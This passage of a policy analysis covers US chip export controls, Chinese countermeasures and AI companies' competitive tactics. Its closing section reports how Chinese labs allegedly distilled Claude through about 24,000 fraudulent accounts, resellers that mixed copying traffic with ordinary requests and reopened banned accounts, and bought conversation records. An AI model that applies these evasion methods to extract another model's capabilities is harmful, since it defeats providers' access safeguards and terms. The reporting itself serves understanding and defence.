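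The chip sales were deliberate concessions. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China, which effectively stopped sales, but it changed its mind that summer. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from the chips they sold in China. In December, Trump said Nvidia could also sell the far more powerful H200, in exchange for a 25 percent share.

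The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the second deal into effect in January, replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, an article from a data-centre services firm, names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as the main chips covered. It lists among the terms a 25 percent tariff and a cap that limits the volume a company sells to China to half of what it sells to American customers. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test every shipment. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government collects its share as an import tariff when the Taiwanese-made chips arrive for testing.

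The H200's TPP is more than three times the threshold, but Nvidia had already moved on to the Blackwell generation. Letting China buy the previous generation is close to the sliding scale that Sullivan rejected in 2022.

Chipmakers normally bear the loss from a ban, but under the H200 deal's revenue share, the US Treasury also loses money when the government refuses a licence. At a 25 percent rate, for example, $10 billion of Nvidia chip sales would bring the government $2.5 billion.

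### Renting chips in another country

Until November 2026 the controls mostly covered where chips went and who bought them, so a Chinese company could still rent Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. Political Wire's *New Rule Just Gave America the Edge Over China in AI* (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that these rentals, most notably in Malaysia, gave Chinese companies as much as a quarter of their computing power. According to Introl, the House of Representatives had voted 369 to 22 for a bill to restrict the practice.

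The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closed this route with effect from November 19. It requires a licence to supply AI chips to any data centre abroad that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. A data centre that starts serving such customers later also needs a licence. The rule uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI in general, following an executive order on terminology.

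Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, or about 760 H100s. Companies train frontier models on far more chips, typically tens of thousands. The limit also applies across linked data centres, so a Chinese company cannot avoid it by renting 500 chips from each of ten linked sites.

Data centres that already served large Chinese customers have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule exempts the commercial recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use, because BIS does not consider these systems the same threat to national security.

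Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that chips will be passed on. Shipments to American companies there are exempt if the exporter reports them, so an American company could fill a data centre in Malaysia without the licence a Malaysian competitor would need for the same chips. BIS says that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower status under American export law.

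The rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use factories in other countries. Factories must presume that certain advanced chips are AI chips, and BIS now allows fewer ways to prove otherwise. Without such limits, a country cut off from Nvidia's chips could design its own and have factories abroad make them.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not write its own rule on remote access to AI chips. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The press release made public a disagreement within the government that had already affected enforcement of the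 older rules.

### The delay over Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a data-centre company in Singapore that began as part of a Chinese gaming business. In 2024, American officials started investigating whether it was sending restricted Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In May 2025 the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its sales records, and the next month Nvidia stopped selling to the company. American and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed at about the same time, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026).

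BIS did not put Megaspeed on its Entity List, the government's main trade blacklist, until November 23, 2026, 17 months after Nvidia cut it off. By then, press reports about Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed had caused a scandal. BIS listed seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, six of them linked to Megaspeed and one to the Chinese technology group Alibaba.

BIS will deny licences to all seven companies by default. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), a blog post that quotes the order, notes that BIS cites a significant risk of diversion but does not say that any occurred. A government can blacklist a company without proving that it broke the law, so a lack of proof does not fully explain the delay.

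Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, saying that other departments were pushing for the listing while "Commerce had the pen" (*US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis*, 2026). Trump defended Lutnick, saying he was being careful not to upset China. *Recursive Self-Denial*, an analysis by Rhodium Group, a research firm that studies the Chinese economy, mentions reports that Commerce paused its investigation after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted BIS.

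Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, questioned whether the listing covered Nvidia's foreign-made chips, because it left out a footnote that usually makes this explicit. BIS answered that its other rules already covered all AI chips. Lawyers may settle the point, but a company subject to the listing would be unwise to rely on McGuire's doubt.

### Cutting off models, including allies

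Rivals can get advanced AI through finished models as well as chips. On June 12, 2026, the US government used export law to restrict finished models, issuing an order on foreign nationals that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the order on June 30. Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

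The order was a poor way to hold China back. Anthropic already refused to serve companies under Chinese control, so the order took away little that China could openly buy. It gave British hospitals and Japanese banks the same status as Chinese military laboratories, and most of the organisations that lost access were customers in the United States and friendly countries.

The explanations for the restrictions do not point to a plan to weaken allies. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that Commerce acted after reviewing national security concerns. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official behind the American-led AI supply chain partnership Pax Silica, said the restrictions were meant to keep infrastructure safe, according to *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep* (The Star, 2026). But Helberg was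 speaking in late July. On July 1, *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reported that the government had still not told Anthropic why it had imposed the restrictions.

Allies could reasonably worry about this whatever the motive was. The United States had shown that it could cut off their access to the best AI models they had, overnight and without consulting them. It had also shown that it had no ready way to treat friends differently from rivals, which the diffusion rule's tiers had at least done. These allies control equipment that the United States wants to keep from China, and they may be less willing to give up Chinese sales if they cannot count on American models in return.

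The November rule removed the diffusion rule's export category for model parameters, so the government ended 2026 with detailed rules for chips but without that general control on models. The June order was improvised, and companies and allies cannot easily predict when the government might issue another.

### Why Washington wavers

Money accounts for some of the retreats. Nvidia wants its Chinese customers back, and the revenue deals gave the government a share of the proceeds. The companies also lobby for looser restrictions.

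China can also retaliate. The Affiliates Rule extended blacklist restrictions to companies at least half owned by a listed firm, to stop Chinese companies from buying through subsidiaries. After about six weeks, the United States suspended it from November 10, 2025 to November 9, 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). In exchange, China offered general licences to export rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*. American industry needs these materials, so the United States gave up the rule to end China's restrictions on them.

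Diplomacy can delay or hasten the controls. Trump said the delay over Megaspeed was meant to avoid upsetting China, but the government released its remote-access rule days before he left to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. Officials may have wanted a stronger position in the talks, or those who favoured controls may have used the scandal to act while they could.

Some people also oppose strict controls on strategic grounds. Rhodium Group attributes this argument to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and others who see recursive self-improvement as another step in the normal development of AI. The argument is that China will build its own industry faster if it cannot get American compute, and that keeping China dependent on that compute lets the United States threaten to cut it off in a dispute.

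The argument has some force, since Britain's industrialists made a similar complaint about the ban on exporting machines. But dependence gives leverage only if the supplier can and will cut off the supply. A chip already in a Chinese data centre will keep running through a dispute, whereas a cloud company can stop renting out its chips within minutes, so renting gives much more leverage than selling H200s. The argument also depends on China accepting its dependence, and Rhodium Group reports that Beijing is trying to do without American chips to build up its own industry.

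Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls, by contrast, think the United States has a limited time to use its lead in compute before full recursive self-improvement, and that delay would give up that lead. They also argue that if the technology is dangerous enough to require limits on the pace of development, the United States can safely slow down only if China does too. This is the same safety argument for having a lead that follows from Armstrong's model.

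Rhodium Group estimated how many times more compute the United States would have than Chinese companies under each policy. In its transactional scenario, Chinese companies rent compute from large American cloud companies. In its strict scenario, the US government stops smuggling, limits remote access and withdraws the H200 licences. The table gives the American lead in 2030.

| American policy | China's own chip production grows slowly | China's own chip production grows fast |
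|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

Strict controls leave the United States further ahead in both columns, but critics argue that China's production would grow slowly under the transactional policy and fast under the strict one. If the critics are completely right, the US lead in 2030 is 5 to 1 under either policy. The strict policy would also give the United States a bigger lead before then, since Rhodium Group expects it to double the gap in 2027 from six times to 12 times.

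On these estimates, the critics can at best argue that strict controls would make little difference to the American lead in 2030. Their case would be stronger after that, because a China with its own large chip industry could keep expanding beyond American control. Strict controls are therefore the better choice for someone who expects a few months around full recursive self-improvement to decide the race, but there is more reason to keep China as a customer if the competition will be gradual and last decades. Chipmaking equipment matters so much because, on the same estimates, China's own chip production could reduce the American lead under strict controls from 17:1 to 5:1.

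Rhodium Group thinks a muddled mix of the two policies is more likely than either one alone. That mix could have the drawbacks of both, since Beijing would keep building its own industry while the United States gave up part of its lead.

### Talking to Xi about AI

The US chip controls have not stopped the two governments from talking about AI, though they have agreed on little. In November 2024, two years after the controls began, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The statement was useful, but it did not require either side to slow its research, and neither could easily check what the other was doing.

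Trump has been willing to discuss AI with Xi, but not to go much further. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that he refused to cooperate in early October 2026, despite progress at a summit with Xi. He also announced a voluntary accord on concerns about AI, signed by the leaders of six large American technology companies.

His refusal makes it harder to see the chip controls as a way to gain time for safety, because a government with that aim would have good reason to find out whether its rival would slow down too. But it does not prove that he wants a race no matter what, since he may expect China to cheat, as in the trust dilemma.

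### Which motive fits best

The wish to stay ahead explains most of the controls. Sullivan stated it openly, and BIS says its remote-access rule will make it harder for companies from China and other embargoed countries to train advanced models on American chips. That includes Chinese companies with no military customers. The exemption for American companies in the five added countries fits this motive too. The Wall Street Journal observed that chips China can no longer rent could go to American companies, which would also help the United States stay ahead.

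Some evidence also suggests that officials fear what AI could do in the wrong hands. BIS justifies the remote-access rule by saying that advanced AI could help develop weapons of mass destruction, support cyberattacks or spread disinformation, and it exempts shopping recommendations. The June order is the best example because it restricted an American company and citizens of allied countries, as a government worried about dangerous capabilities would. But the order lasted only 18 days. A government driven mainly by this fear would not have offered China H200s for a 25 percent share, since the fee doesn't make dangerous uses any safer.

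The third motive, gaining time to be careful, has the least support. Advocates of speed limits make this argument, but in four years of chip controls the government has not required American laboratories to use any of the lead for a general slowdown, and a voluntary accord is a weak substitute for such a requirement.

The H200 sales also count against the simplest version of the first motive. A government convinced that the winner of the race would gain permanent dominance would be very unlikely to sell good chips to its only serious rival in return for a quarter of the sale price. Either the people who approved the sales did not expect anyone to gain such dominance soon, or they thought China would get little from the chips. The American record is therefore good evidence that a leader will try to hold back its rival, but not that it will put this above every other goal.

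American policy also has no single motive. Bessent wanted Megaspeed on the blacklist while Lutnick's department held back, and the Treasury and the National Security Council eventually wrote a rule for BIS to issue. Chinese leaders trying to predict American policy have to guess which officials will be in charge of it next year. Congress may soon give those officials less discretion. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* reports that members of both parties are preparing to attach bills restricting chips and chipmaking equipment to the annual defence law.

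Officials will decide on licences under the remote-access rule case by case, so their decisions will reveal more about US policy than the rule itself does. If they refuse nearly all the large Chinese customers that apply before the February deadline, they will be following Sullivan's policy of keeping the largest possible lead. If they approve many in return for fees or trade concessions, they will be treating the lead as one more thing to bargain with.

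## What China has done in response

China has responded to American export controls with export controls of its own. It has also turned away AI chips that the United States was willing to sell, which is surprising if China wants to catch up as fast as it can.

### Minerals as leverage

China refines more than 90 percent of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in strong magnets, electronics and missiles. It is also the main producer of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need. In December 2024, the day after the United States extended its chip controls, China's commerce ministry issued Announcement No. 46. Under it, officials would in principle refuse exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States, and would examine graphite exports more strictly. In April 2025, two days after Trump announced sweeping new tariffs, the ministry began requiring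 licences to export seven rare earths to any country.

The rules of October 2025 went much further. According to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), they were the first of China's rare-earth controls to reach products made abroad, as American chip rules have done for years. Announcement No. 61 covered listed foreign products, such as magnets, if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of their value. A Japanese company selling $10,000 of magnets to a Korean customer would have needed Beijing's permission if they contained $10 of Chinese rare earths. Officials were to decide case by case on exports meant for the most advanced chips or for AI with possible military uses, so they could have slowed AI chip production outside China.

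The ministry announced these rules ten days after the American Affiliates Rule. The two governments suspended both for a year that November, after Trump and Xi met in South Korea. When the year ended, China extended its own pause by only two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). People's Daily Online's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) describes a similar short extension for gallium and the other materials in the 2024 announcement.

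| Chinese control | Announced | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No exports of dual-use goods to American military users | December 2024 | In force |
| No gallium, germanium, antimony or superhard materials for the United States; stricter checks on graphite | December 2024 | Suspended until January 27, 2027 |
| Licences for seven rare earths, including two used in high-performance magnets | April 2025 | In force |
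| Five more rare earths, processing equipment, battery materials and foreign-made products | October 2025 | Suspended until January 10, 2027 |

This looks more like bargaining than an attempt to slow American AI, since a government trying to do that would have kept the October rules. The threat did not stop Washington from issuing its rule against renting chips abroad on November 16, 2026, a week after China had extended the first pause. The commerce ministry objected the next day, but on November 24 it extended the second pause anyway. The ministry may have wanted to protect the trade talks, or thought the new rule less damaging than the Affiliates Rule, which had affected thousands of Chinese subsidiaries.

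Using the threat also gives customers a reason to find other suppliers. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay critical of American policy, predicts that Western countries will have to rebuild the whole supply chain at great expense. As with uranium after 1945, how long this takes will matter more than China's current market share.

### Turning down permitted chips

In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip. When Washington allowed sales of the much stronger H200 in early 2026, Beijing held up the purchases. Feng (2026) explains in *Game-changer?* that this was part of a drive for technological self-sufficiency.

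The government relented a little in July 2026. Officials told Alibaba, DeepSeek and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, that they could buy some H200s if they explained why a Chinese chip would not be adequate. They wanted the companies to use the Nvidia chips for training models and Chinese ones for inference, which means running finished models. The total was likely to be below 200,000 chips. *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (Zafar, 2026) puts that at less than half of what the companies had requested. When the first deliveries arrived in August, most of the chips that the US had approved for each buyer still had to stay outside mainland China, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

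By early November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large imports, though several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) also reports that a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland, about three times as much as a year earlier. At that price, 1,000 servers would cost roughly 4 billion yuan more than the year before. American controls caused some of the increase, but Beijing could have relieved the shortage by letting in the stored chips. They would fill 12 clusters of 50,000, each large enough to train a frontier model.

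China's opportunity to buy US-approved AI chips from Nvidia may have passed. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that in November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping the chips to China after selling $2.4 billion worth in a single quarter. She did not say why, or whether sales would resume.

A made-up example shows when it makes sense to refuse a better foreign chip. Suppose a country gets 100 units of computing power a year if it buys chips abroad. If it buys at home, it gets 60 in the first year, and the yearly amount rises by 20 each year because its chipmakers learn from making and selling more chips. The table gives the running total. In the last column, the foreign supplier cuts the country off after two years, and its own industry starts from 60.

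| Years | Buys at home | Buys abroad | Buys abroad, cut off after year two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 140 | 200 | 200 |
| 3 | 240 | 300 | 260 |
| 4 | 360 | 400 | 340 |
| 5 | 500 | 500 | 440 |

Refusing foreign chips would take five years to leave China better off than buying them, or at most four if the supply were cut off. Beijing's policy is therefore reasonable if it expects a long competition and an unreliable supplier, and frequent changes in American policy since 2022 have given it good reason to doubt the supply. The policy would be a serious mistake if full recursive self-improvement were two years away.

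### Chips made in China

The Chinese government supports its chip industry with money and guaranteed customers. The third phase of its main chip investment fund, set up in May 2024, has 344 billion yuan, about as much as the first two phases combined. Officials have reportedly told data centres built with state funds not to use foreign AI chips. The guaranteed customers may matter as much as the money, because a chip company needs programmers to write software for its processors, and programmers are unlikely to do so until many people own the processors.

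Huawei, the telecoms company that makes the Ascend line of AI chips, is the main domestic supplier. In September 2025 it published plans for new Ascend chips every year until 2028, and press reports said it aimed to make about 600,000 of its leading model, the 910C, in 2026. Beijing left about the same number of H200s in Hong Kong, and the H200 is a stronger chip than the 910C.

*US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, describes other Chinese chip companies, including Cambricon, which designs AI processors, and NAURA, which makes some of the machines that chip factories need. SMIC, the largest Chinese chip manufacturer, could process about 1.12 million wafers a month by the end of September, a tenth more than a year earlier. That figure covers every kind of chip, including simple ones for cars and appliances,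 so it is a poor measure of AI chip capacity. The telecoms analyst Xiang Ligang told the newspaper that the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits, remain a bottleneck.

A country with weaker chips can partly compensate by linking more of them together, but it then has to pay for extra electricity and equipment. This is a smaller obstacle for inference, which a company can divide among many separate machines, than for training one very large model. Xiang expects the gap between the best Chinese and American models to last "quite some time", but thinks China can match or beat the United States at making useful AI cheap. State newspapers have little reason to exaggerate Chinese weaknesses, so the prediction of a lasting gap is probably the more reliable one.

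### People and companies

Since early 2026, leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek have faced limits on foreign travel. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a September Bloomberg report, says that the spouses and children of some executives in AI and chipmaking now also need permission to go abroad, even for a short trip. The reports rest on unnamed sources, who expect the list of people to grow. China already had similar limits for nuclear scientists and the heads of state companies.

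Published State Council rules that took effect on September 15, 2026 now allow China to bar citizens from leaving if they endanger the country's "industrial or technological security". People who break the rules on importing and exporting technology can also face exit bans. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore told AFP that the terms are vague and easy to adjust (*China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, The New Indian Express, 2026). Outsiders will learn how broadly the rules apply only from individual cases.

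Britain also tried to stop its craftsmen from emigrating in the eighteenth century, but some left in secret. Border controls are much stricter now, but they cannot stop people who have already left. Bloomberg points out that ambitious researchers may now emigrate early in their careers, before anyone considers them important enough to stop.

The government has also shown that a company cannot escape its control by moving abroad. Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as web research on its own. Its developer began in China, moved to Singapore in the summer of 2025 and laid off Chinese staff. Meta bought it that December for a reported $2 billion. In April 2026 China's planning agency announced that the takeover had been prohibited under the country's security review of foreign investment, and ordered the parties to undo it, according to China Daily's *Manus to continue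 independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026).

After China blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, Meta cut Manus off from its data systems in June, while the founders looked for $1 billion to buy the company back (Stan, 2026, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*). By September the founders were running Manus again, though China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026) says it was still unclear who would own it. Beijing was more likely trying to stop other start-ups from moving abroad and selling themselves to Americans than protecting a secret that could decide the race, since Manus had relied on other companies' models when it launched.

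### Giving the models away

China guards its engineers and start-ups, yet its companies let anyone download many of their best models. The companies release these open-weight models to attract developers and publicity, and to let foreign customers run them without sending data to China. This also saves scarce chips, because the people who download a model supply the computing power to run it.

Open-weight models also put pressure on the leaders' prices. Suppose an American company sells 100 units of AI work at a price of 10, and each unit costs 4 to provide, leaving 600 for research. A Chinese developer then releases a slightly weaker model that any cloud company can run and sell for 5. If the American company cuts its price to 7 and still loses a fifth of its sales, it has 240 left. The Chinese developer can cause this loss without earning anything from the model itself. The effect is probably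 smaller on difficult work, where open models are further behind and customers have more reason to pay for the best.

Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University sees this competition as one reason Amodei wants to restrict Chinese companies, according to People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). Open models can also help Chinese hardware makers. DeepSeek has released the weights of V4 Pro, and a free software project lets developers run it on several of Huawei's Ascend systems. A foreign company that learns to use DeepSeek's models becomes a more likely customer for Huawei's chips, though it is not obliged to buy them.

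The drawback of open release is that everyone else gets the model too, including American laboratories with far more chips to run it on. This matters little to a follower, whose models are seldom ahead of what the leader already has. But if a Chinese company were the first to build an AI that could do AI research without people, publishing it would be a poor way to keep a decisive lead, because the United States could run several times as many copies as China could. If the leading Chinese companies all began to keep their best models private, that would suggest they thought they had something worth hiding, although they might also just want the revenue.

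### What Beijing is racing for

China's main official plan for AI, the State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, focuses on putting AI to use. It calls for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 percent adoption by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030, but sets no date for AGI. *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that China's leading AI developers are civilian companies working on civilian applications, and that American officials and think tanks created the idea of a winner-takes-all race.

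William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of Georgetown University disagree. They argue that Chinese state-backed institutes are pursuing AGI by several routes that Americans tend to overlook, including designs modelled on the brain and robots that learn by acting in the world. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, has also named AGI as the company's goal, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a step towards superintelligence.

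Civilian ownership is weak evidence that a model has no military importance, since the American armed forces used Claude, a commercial model, to choose targets in Iran. The company leaders' statements are also weak evidence, because talk of superintelligence helps attract investors and staff. The government's sacrifices for its aims are better evidence. If Chinese leaders had expected the race to end within a year or two, they would probably have put the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong to work. Leaders who feared an American superintelligence might still have refused American chips for fear of hidden faults. But the government let companies use some of the chips, particularly for training, so fear of sabotage cannot be the whole explanation.

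That exception also shows that Beijing cares about the frontier. Its conduct suggests that its first priorities are widespread adoption and independence from American suppliers, with models good enough to stay close to the leaders. Some Chinese companies, meanwhile, are aiming for AGI. Beijing's priorities could change quickly. The factories, engineers and chips needed for adoption would also be useful in a race for superintelligence, so other governments might see little difference until China was well into that race.

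### China's terms for cooperation

On September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay calling for a global slowdown in AI development. He also asked the United States to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and predicted that such measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". He accepted that the slowdown would require Chinese cooperation.

China's commerce ministry took Amodei's essay as more evidence that Washington wants "technological hegemony", according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Castillo and Chan (2026), in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, attribute the official reply to the foreign ministry instead. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that fearmongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI. Castillo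 and Chan report that the commerce ministry had accused the United States of seeking a "monopoly of the AI industry" a few days earlier, in response to American complaints about distillation. The two ministries' objections are much the same.

Xiang called Amodei's position contradictory because it asks China to cooperate while trying to slow it down. The leader can pursue both aims if it offers to relax its controls in return for verified restraint. Without such an offer, a follower has little reason to agree to a slowdown that would preserve its rival's lead. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asks how cooperation on safety is supposed to work while the United States restricts China's access to computing power.

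China's proposals for governing AI emphasize access to the technology. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 says every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, and opposes technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures that disrupt the supply chain. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai, and the government published an action plan that includes help for developing countries, shared open-source technology and common safety standards. By this reasoning, American chip controls hinder safe AI, whereas Amodei thinks safe AI depends partly on them.

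The proposals suit a follower, which has more to gain from shared technology than the leader does. They are also hard to reconcile with China's conduct, since the October 2025 mineral rules were unilateral and could have disrupted supply chains in dozens of countries. In Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese government trade institute, defends the country's mineral controls as a way to protect national security and prevent greater international instability, and American officials defend their chip controls in nearly the same words.

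## How AI companies hold back their competitors

AI companies hold one another back with contracts, high salaries and large orders for equipment. Much of this is ordinary business. Software firms, for example, have long forbidden competitors to use their products to build copies. Other acts are hard to explain unless a company's leaders think it matters who builds powerful AI first. They may think so if the company gives up income an ordinary firm would keep, or includes terms about AGI in its contracts.

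### Refusing to sell to a competitor

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbid customers to use their models to develop competing models. The rule is very broad because the models can write software and answer questions on almost anything, so many customers could end up competing with their supplier. This gives the companies a lot of room to decide whom to cut off.

In June 2025 Anthropic ended most of Windsurf's direct access to its Claude models with less than five days' notice. Windsurf made a popular tool for programmers, and OpenAI was reportedly about to buy it for $3 billion. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said it would be odd for Anthropic to be selling Claude to OpenAI, and that the company was short of computing power and wanted to keep it for long-term customers. The purchase fell through and another start-up bought Windsurf. Anthropic soon restored Windsurf's access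 to Claude, so it had objected to the expected owner rather than the product.

Two months later Anthropic cut off OpenAI's own access to Claude. It said that OpenAI's engineers had broken its terms by using Claude's coding tools shortly before the launch of GPT-5. OpenAI replied that testing competitors' models was standard practice, and added that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's models. Anthropic said it would keep allowing access for safety tests and comparisons. OpenAI had models of its own that were about as good, so the ban is unlikely to have changed who was ahead.

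Anthropic's treatment of Chinese-owned customers is harder to explain as ordinary business. Since September 2025 it has refused to serve any company with majority owners in China or another unsupported region, wherever that company operates. Anthropic's head of national security testified to the Senate that no other frontier company had gone so far (Chhabra 2025, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*). An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost the company sales in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Some of the excluded firms belong to groups that build competing models, but a company that cared only about profit would probably have kept serving the others.

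A ban based on majority ownership is easy to get around, because a Chinese shareholder with 49 percent of a Singapore company may still run it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) reports that Anthropic's updated policy, in force since November 12, also covers companies controlled by people in unsupported regions. Anthropic calls this a clarification. OpenAI has concentrated on middlemen. Since November 20, it has required approval for routers, which pass each user's request to one of several companies' models, and it expects routers to investigate suspected violations. A router can hide who the real customer is, so enforcing a ban on certain customers depends on the router's checks.

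Both companies have also tightened their limits on using their outputs to train outside models, mainly out of concern about distillation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Export Controls and AI-Output Rules Pressure Chinese AI Developers* (2026) notes that these limits fall short of a general ban.

### Learning from a rival's model

In distillation, the follower sends a large number of tasks to a finished model, records the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. Otherwise, it would have to pay experts to write the examples, or let its model find good answers by trial and error, which takes a great deal of computing power. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and that practice is uncontroversial.

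Besides answers, the teacher can supply step-by-step reasoning for the student to imitate. It can also grade the student's work, which is valuable in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says DeepSeek used Claude for both purposes. DeepSeek also had Claude write harmless answers to politically sensitive questions, probably to teach its own models to avoid topics that China censors.

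Anthropic published these accusations on February 23, 2026. Eleven days earlier, OpenAI had told a US House committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American work and using new methods to disguise this, the Taipei Times (2026) reported. In September, Anthropic extended its accusations to seven Chinese laboratories, including Alibaba, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). The table gives the figures for four of them.

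| Accused company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | What it was after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, marking, inoffensive answers on politics |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, using tools and computers |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding and using tools |
| Alibaba, in one operation | 151 million | Step-by-step reasoning |

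DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Anthropic's models. Each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges, which would not look strange for a busy programmer. The accounts stood out as a group because hundreds of them sent tens of thousands of variations on the same request. Most belonged to resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with ordinary customers' requests. When Anthropic closed one account, the reseller opened another.

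Anthropic got its clearest view of the process from MiniMax, because it noticed the copying while it was still going on. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half of its requests to that model within 24 hours. By September some laboratories had found ways to copy Claude without querying it themselves. ClawBeat mentions companies that bought records of other people's conversations from resellers, or quietly passed their own customers' requests on to Claude.

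A fairly small number of good examples can be enough to teach a model a skill. In January 2025 DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples produced with its R1 model to make several smaller models much better at reasoning. But the model being taught must already be fairly capable, and that takes far more data. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens (the pieces of words that models read and write), they would total about 300 billion tokens. That is only 2 percent of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek used for the basic training of V3, the model underneath R1. Distillation can therefore save a follower much of the work of finishing a model, but the follower still needs chips for the basic training.

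### What the accused companies say

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not publicly responded to the February accusations when TechInformed reported them. DeepSeek had answered a similar accusation in 2025, during the peer review of its paper on R1. It said it had not trained R1 on reasoning copied from OpenAI's models, but that its basic training data came from the web and might include text those models had written. This is plausible, because the web contains a lot of such text. But the answer concerns R1 and doesn't address the later accusations about Claude.

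The American government has taken the companies' side. On September 8, 2026, US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation, or extracting abilities from American models (EconoTimes, *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*, 2026). Three weeks later, OpenAI accused the Chinese lab Moonshot of distillation on a large scale (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

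Several companies and agencies are unlikely to have made up the same claims of distillation, and Anthropic says other companies saw some of the same culprits on their own systems. The figures are weaker evidence of how much distillation helped the accused laboratories. Nobody outside those laboratories knows how many of the exchanges went into training, and EconoTimes notes that the disclosures do not show how much Chinese AI as a whole depends on distillation. The accusers also have an interest in the outcome, since they want new laws and sell the models they say were distilled.

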